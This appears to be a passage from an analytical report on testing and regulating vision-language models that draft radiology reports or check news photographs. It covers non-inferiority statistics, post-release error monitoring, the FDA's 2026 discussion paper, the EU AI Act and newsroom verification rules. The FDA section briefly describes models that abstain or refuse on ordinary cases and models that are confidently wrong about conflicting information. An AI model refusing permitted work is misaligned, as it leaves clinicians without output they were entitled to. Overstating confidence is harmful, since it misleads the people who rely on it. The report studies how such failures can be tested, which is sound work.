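When radiologists already do the task, the natural standard is their own error rate. A non-inferiority test asks whether the new method is worse than the old one by less than a stated margin, Δ. It passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference lies below Δ:

(p_new − p_old) + 1.96 × √[p_new(1 − p_new)/n + p_old(1 − p_old)/n] < Δ

Suppose radiologists make a serious error in 3 per cent of reports without drafts, and the hospital sets Δ at 1 percentage point. If drafts make no difference, the study needs about 4,600 reports in each group for an 80 per cent chance of passing. The table shows three possible results.

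| Serious errors without drafts | Serious errors with drafts | Difference (points) | Upper limit (points) | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 of 4,600 | 147 of 4,600 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 138 of 4,600 | 155 of 4,600 | 0.37 | 1.09 | Not shown |
| 12 of 400 | 12 of 400 | 0 | 2.36 | Not shown |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant, but the study doesn't show that the methods are equivalent, because it can't rule out a difference larger than the margin. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies of equivalence from the 1990s, 59 of which mistakenly claimed equivalence on the basis of a non-significant difference. In the third row, the two groups have identical results, but the study is so small that serious errors could have risen by more than two points. Approximate formulas like this one can also be unreliable in small and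 medium samples (Shan, Amei and Young, 2015, *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*), so a study with only a dozen errors per group should use exact methods.

The number of test cases needed depends mostly on the margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* says researchers must fix it before the study starts, because anyone who sets it after seeing the data can get whatever result they want. The margin should be small, and the new method's benefit has to justify the loss the margin permits. In the example above, a margin of 1 percentage point would let serious errors rise by a third, or 10 more per 1,000 reports. If drafts saved 29 seconds per report, as in the hospital system that Huang and colleagues studied, radiologists would save about eight hours over those 1,000 reports. That doesn't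 seem to justify the extra errors, so a tool whose main benefit is speed needs a much smaller margin.

Published margins can be wide. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* tested whether radiologists could read one view of each breast instead of two. The researchers expected a sensitivity of 90 per cent with two views and set the margin at 10 points, which required 112 pairs of readings with cancer. They justified the margin by saying that a larger fall would be unacceptable, which only restates it. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent would double the number of missed cancers.

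A VLM needs a separate test on knowledge conflicts, because it could pass on the average of all cases and still fail on many conflicts. If conflicts are 0.5 per cent of cases, and radiologists fail on 10 per cent of them and the model on 40 per cent, the difference adds only 0.15 points to the overall error rate, well within a 1-point margin. With a margin of 5 points and a 10 per cent failure rate in current practice, the separate test needs about 570 conflicts in each group.

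### Results by site, population and type of conflict

A good overall result can hide a weakness on one type of conflict. Suppose a model makes no errors on 300 conflicts, 60 from each of five types. The upper limit on its error rate is 1 per cent for that mix but nearly 5 per cent for each type. If the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence in all five limits at once, each rises to about 7 per cent. If one type dominates at a hospital and the developer publishes only the total, the hospital has almost no basis for its decision.

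Conflicts are also more common at some sites than at others, so the same model can have different overall error rates. If the developer publishes failure rates for each type of conflict, each hospital can weight them by how often it sees each type. Those rates may also differ between hospitals, however. Korevaar and colleagues stress that a test's accuracy typically varies with the setting.

The FDA recommends that test sets contain enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or scans from different equipment, to give an estimate and confidence interval for each. It expects a group to be large enough for a statistically significant result only if the developer makes a specific claim about that group. For a newsroom, the corresponding groups would be languages, regions and kinds of event.

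### Detecting a rise in errors after release

A test before release can't cover a new scanner or a later fault in the records system. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose regular hypothesis tests of whether performance has fallen by more than an amount set in advance. They also recommend separate tests for changes in the incoming cases. Many of these tests don't need correct answers, so they can give an early warning. The proposal covers predictive models but not generative ones, whose reports are harder to grade.

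Small increases in error are easy to miss from week to week. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart adds them up. If x_t is the number of errors in week t, then

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

and the chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. Suppose a hospital has experts check 200 random reports a week and expects about 4.4 serious errors. It wants to notice if the number rises to 8, so it sets k at 6 and h at 7.

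| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| S_t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The alarm comes in week 7. A single week with nine or more errors would occur by chance about twice a year, so week 5 alone would prove little. A lower h would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes this trade-off for charts that follow particular groups of patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports that radiology researchers have also used such charts to track changes in the images.

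This chart would almost certainly miss a model that got worse only on conflicts. With one conflict in every 200 reports, a rise in the failure rate on conflicts from 40 to 80 per cent would add only 0.4 errors a week. A hospital can detect such a decline by rerunning a fixed set of conflicts at regular intervals and after every update. It should also count how many incoming cases contain a conflict that software can recognise, such as a note and a film that name different sides of the body. A sudden rise in that count would reveal a records fault before anyone had graded a report. Neither check would detect a new kind of conflict that the hospital had not anticipated, so experts still need to review random cases.

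## What regulators and newsrooms ask for

Neither medical regulators nor news organisations have a general rule that requires anyone to test how a model handles knowledge conflicts. A company generally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell diagnostic software in the United States, while a newsroom can start checking photographs with a chatbot without such approval.

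### An FDA paper that sets no requirements

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including VLMs that write reports. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The agency states that the paper proposes no policy changes and doesn't tell companies what evidence to submit. The paper also leaves open whether its ideas would require new legal powers.

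The FDA has usually expected developers to test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. Generative AI may have too wide a range of both for this to be practical, according to passages quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For example, a chest X-ray can come with a note that says anything, in any wording.

Binding policy could be years away. Rick Abramson, head of the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. But the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed only years later.

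### Independence and consequences

The FDA is considering rating each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first scale:

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Information that doesn't direct anyone | A score for the risk of future heart disease |
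| Information that directs an action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action supervised by a clinician | Starting a set of clinical orders with a clinician overseeing it |
| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing a medicine without human review |

The risk depends on how much harm a mistake could do as well as on how independently the system acts. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a mistake could do far more harm.

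A drafted radiology report is hard to place on the first scale. It gives information to a specialist who can look at the film, which suggests a low position. But the FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as an action, and many drafts include a diagnosis. The law firm WSGR notes that the same output could rank as higher risk if a generalist reads it instead of a specialist, or if the user can't judge whether it is correct. A radiologist can check a draft against the film, but the reader studies suggest that this won't catch every error.

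The consequences of a rating also aren't fixed yet. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much testing each position would require, or how the positions correspond to the three existing classes of medical device.

### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a two-stage approach to testing devices, in which a developer would first run benchmarks and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. This is similar to how doctors sit exams and then work under supervision, without being tested on every case they might meet. The device tests would apply to the finished product, not just the underlying model, which is sensible because the order of the image slices or the wording of the prompt can change a model's answer.

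Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten areas that the benchmarks could cover, five of which directly concern VLM failures.

| Area | What testers would look for | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | A confident diagnosis when the note contradicts the film |
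| Staying within scope | Answers outside the device's purpose, but also excessive refusal | A model that abstains on ordinary cases |
| Robustness | Answers that change with repetition, wording or input order | A new diagnosis after someone reverses the slices |
| Recognising emergencies | Too little or too much escalation | A missed or invented pneumothorax |
| Communication | Automation bias, among other things | A radiologist who accepts a fluent mistake |

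According to Eglovitch, the FDA lists hallucination among the risks of these devices and notes that hallucinated output may look authentic to users. None of the ten areas is specifically about hallucination. The closest is uncertainty and deferral, which covers abstention. Excessive refusal also counts as a failure, so a device couldn't pass just by declining to answer. But a developer could test uncertainty only on difficult questions about medical guidelines and never include a film that contradicts its note. A good average result on uncertainty would also be weak evidence of how a device handles conflicts, where models can be confidently wrong.

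Clinical confirmation could take five forms. In order of rigour, they are:

1. Running the device on past patient data.
2. Running it alongside normal care without showing anyone its output, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Testing it on actors trained to play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Conducting a prospective study, sometimes with patients assigned at random.

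The FDA emphasises that not every device would need the last of these. For a drafting tool, shadow deployment would show how the model performs on a hospital's real notes and scans from its own scanners, but not whether radiologists correct its mistakes. According to WSGR, the FDA recognises that it may be right to evaluate the clinician and the AI working together. The FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would get without it. In a hospital with no radiologist at night, the alternative could be no reading until morning, so a model that makes more errors than a radiologist might still be worth having.

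One of the FDA's principles for grading is that anyone who judges a device's output should be independent of the companies that made the device and its underlying model, even if the judge is itself a language model. Innolitics welcomes this and suggests that a developer could have people grade 1,000 reports and use those grades to train a model that grades the other 9,000. An independent judge can still be inaccurate, as the many false alarms from the judge in *HalluCXR* showed. Innolitics recommends checking the judge against human graders. That check should report the judge's accuracy separately for faulty and error-free reports.

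### Monitoring in place of proof

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real output, and looking for changes in the patients, the data or the model.

Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch problems that nobody predicted. The argument is strong where a supplier may change the underlying model without notice, but much weaker for rare conflicts, because errors could reach many patients before random samples revealed the problem. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since lighter requirements before release would save its clients money.

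The FDA recently took a more cautious position when it refused, in a letter of 1 April, to exempt certain radiology AI from review before sale. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The petition for exemption concerned software that detects or triages findings, whose output is much easier to grade than a written report. If monitoring can't replace review for that software, it seems unlikely to do so for software that drafts reports.

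### What the comments asked for

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. They came from patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the views of businesses, including device manufacturers and companies that build foundation models (large models that others adapt for their own products). The Chamber supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two manufacturers could describe similar devices, such as those that produce radiology drafts, differently. It also fears that a small difference in how the FDA describes a device could greatly change what the manufacturer has to do.

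The Chamber objects to testing "competency", a term it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks that identify where a system is reliable, where it isn't and what uncertainties remain. This is probably the better approach for VLMs, because a model's overall score doesn't predict how it handles knowledge conflicts. But it helps only if the tasks include such conflicts, and the Chamber's examples, such as gathering patient information and recognising when to escalate, don't include them.

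Radiologists have been working on their own standards. The American College of Radiology (ACR) announced that its experts were preparing a response to the FDA. Earlier in 2026, according to The ICE Community, the ACR's council approved a practice parameter, a professional standard that sets out steps for imaging facilities that use AI. The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which helps practices monitor how their AI performs.

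A draft bill sponsored by Senator Bill Cassidy would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Cassidy is taking comments until 1 December.

### Designation is not clearance

Three companies have received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation for products that draft radiology reports: Cognita in March 2026, Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in November. The designation is meant to speed up development and review. As Mondaq stresses, it doesn't mean the FDA has cleared or approved the product for sale, so a hospital shouldn't treat it as evidence of accuracy.

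Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA determines that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, with radiology among the main fields. One can infer very little about VLMs from that number. In September 2026 the FDA reportedly cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, but that software detects and localises abnormalities rather than writing reports.

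Sources disagree about whether the FDA has cleared any generative AI device. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, while Innolitics names UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. They may be using different definitions, since UpDoc converses with the user but follows a fixed protocol. Neither source names a cleared product that drafts radiology reports, so there seems to be no public precedent for the evidence the FDA would accept for one.

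### European duties from 2028

In the European Union, software that informs a diagnosis already needs approval under the Medical Device Regulation. In most cases, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product afterwards.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including medical devices that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance. They will also have to state its accuracy in the instructions and design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias as a risk to that oversight.

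The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists individually, such as triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A note from the wrong patient arguably counts as one. But the Act doesn't specify measures or thresholds, so a manufacturer could report average accuracy on ordinary films and treat that as enough, unless a technical standard or the notified body requires more.

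### Newsrooms make their own rules

No regulator approves the tools journalists use to check photographs, so the only safeguards are the rules news organisations and fact-checkers set for themselves. The Associated Press, in its *Standards around generative AI* (2023), tells staff to treat anything a generative tool produces as unvetted source material. It says that to check whether a picture is authentic, they should try to identify its original source, run a reverse image search and look for similar reports from trusted media. If they have any doubt, they shouldn't use it.

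An editor who followed these rules would have had a good chance of catching Grok's mistake about the photographs from Gaza. The last rule protects readers from fakes, but it works less well when a model wrongly rejects a genuine picture. If a chatbot wrongly calls a photograph of children's graves AI-generated, an editor may doubt the picture and drop it, which keeps real evidence from readers.

The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles applies whether or not a fact-checker uses AI. Members must prefer primary sources, check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source where possible, and give readers enough detail to repeat the check. A chatbot's answer alone wouldn't meet that standard. But having several sources isn't enough if they all depend on the same one, as with the manipulated pictures of Iran.

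The *Paris Charter on AI and Journalism* (2023), published by Reporters Without Borders and partner organisations, comes closest to requiring testing. It calls for AI systems to be independently evaluated before journalists use them. But the charter is voluntary and covers journalistic ethics in general. It sets no error rate and doesn't describe a test with real and fake photographs or true and false captions.

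### The tests that nobody has to run

The table compares these demands with the behaviour that each kind of question calls for.

| What the model should do | FDA discussion paper (not binding) | EU AI Act | Newsroom rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what is visible, however unusual | Covered only by general tests of accuracy | Declared accuracy, with no separate figure for unusual cases | Staff must check the output |
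| Give the general fact when the picture is an exception | Tests of clinical knowledge, not necessarily with a misleading picture | Not specified | Staff must check the output |
| Look outside the image for its origin | Not addressed | Not specified | Staff must do this themselves |
| Say that the image doesn't show the object | Uncertainty and deferral | Not specified | Not addressed |
| Report that the sources contradict each other | False confidence about contested information | Resilience to inconsistencies | Staff must compare sources |

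The newsroom rules cover how people should use a model's answers but not how to measure how often the model is wrong. The medical rules require or propose testing, but none specifies a test for any of the five rows. A developer could comply without testing its model on an image of a heart on the right, a question about a missing kidney or a note that contradicts the film. None of these rules specifically requires a text-only baseline or a test with swapped images, so a high score could still come largely from the text.

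An FDA reviewer or a notified body could ask for such tests in an individual case. Until a rule requires them, whether anyone runs them will depend on the reviewer, the developer and how insistent the buyer is.
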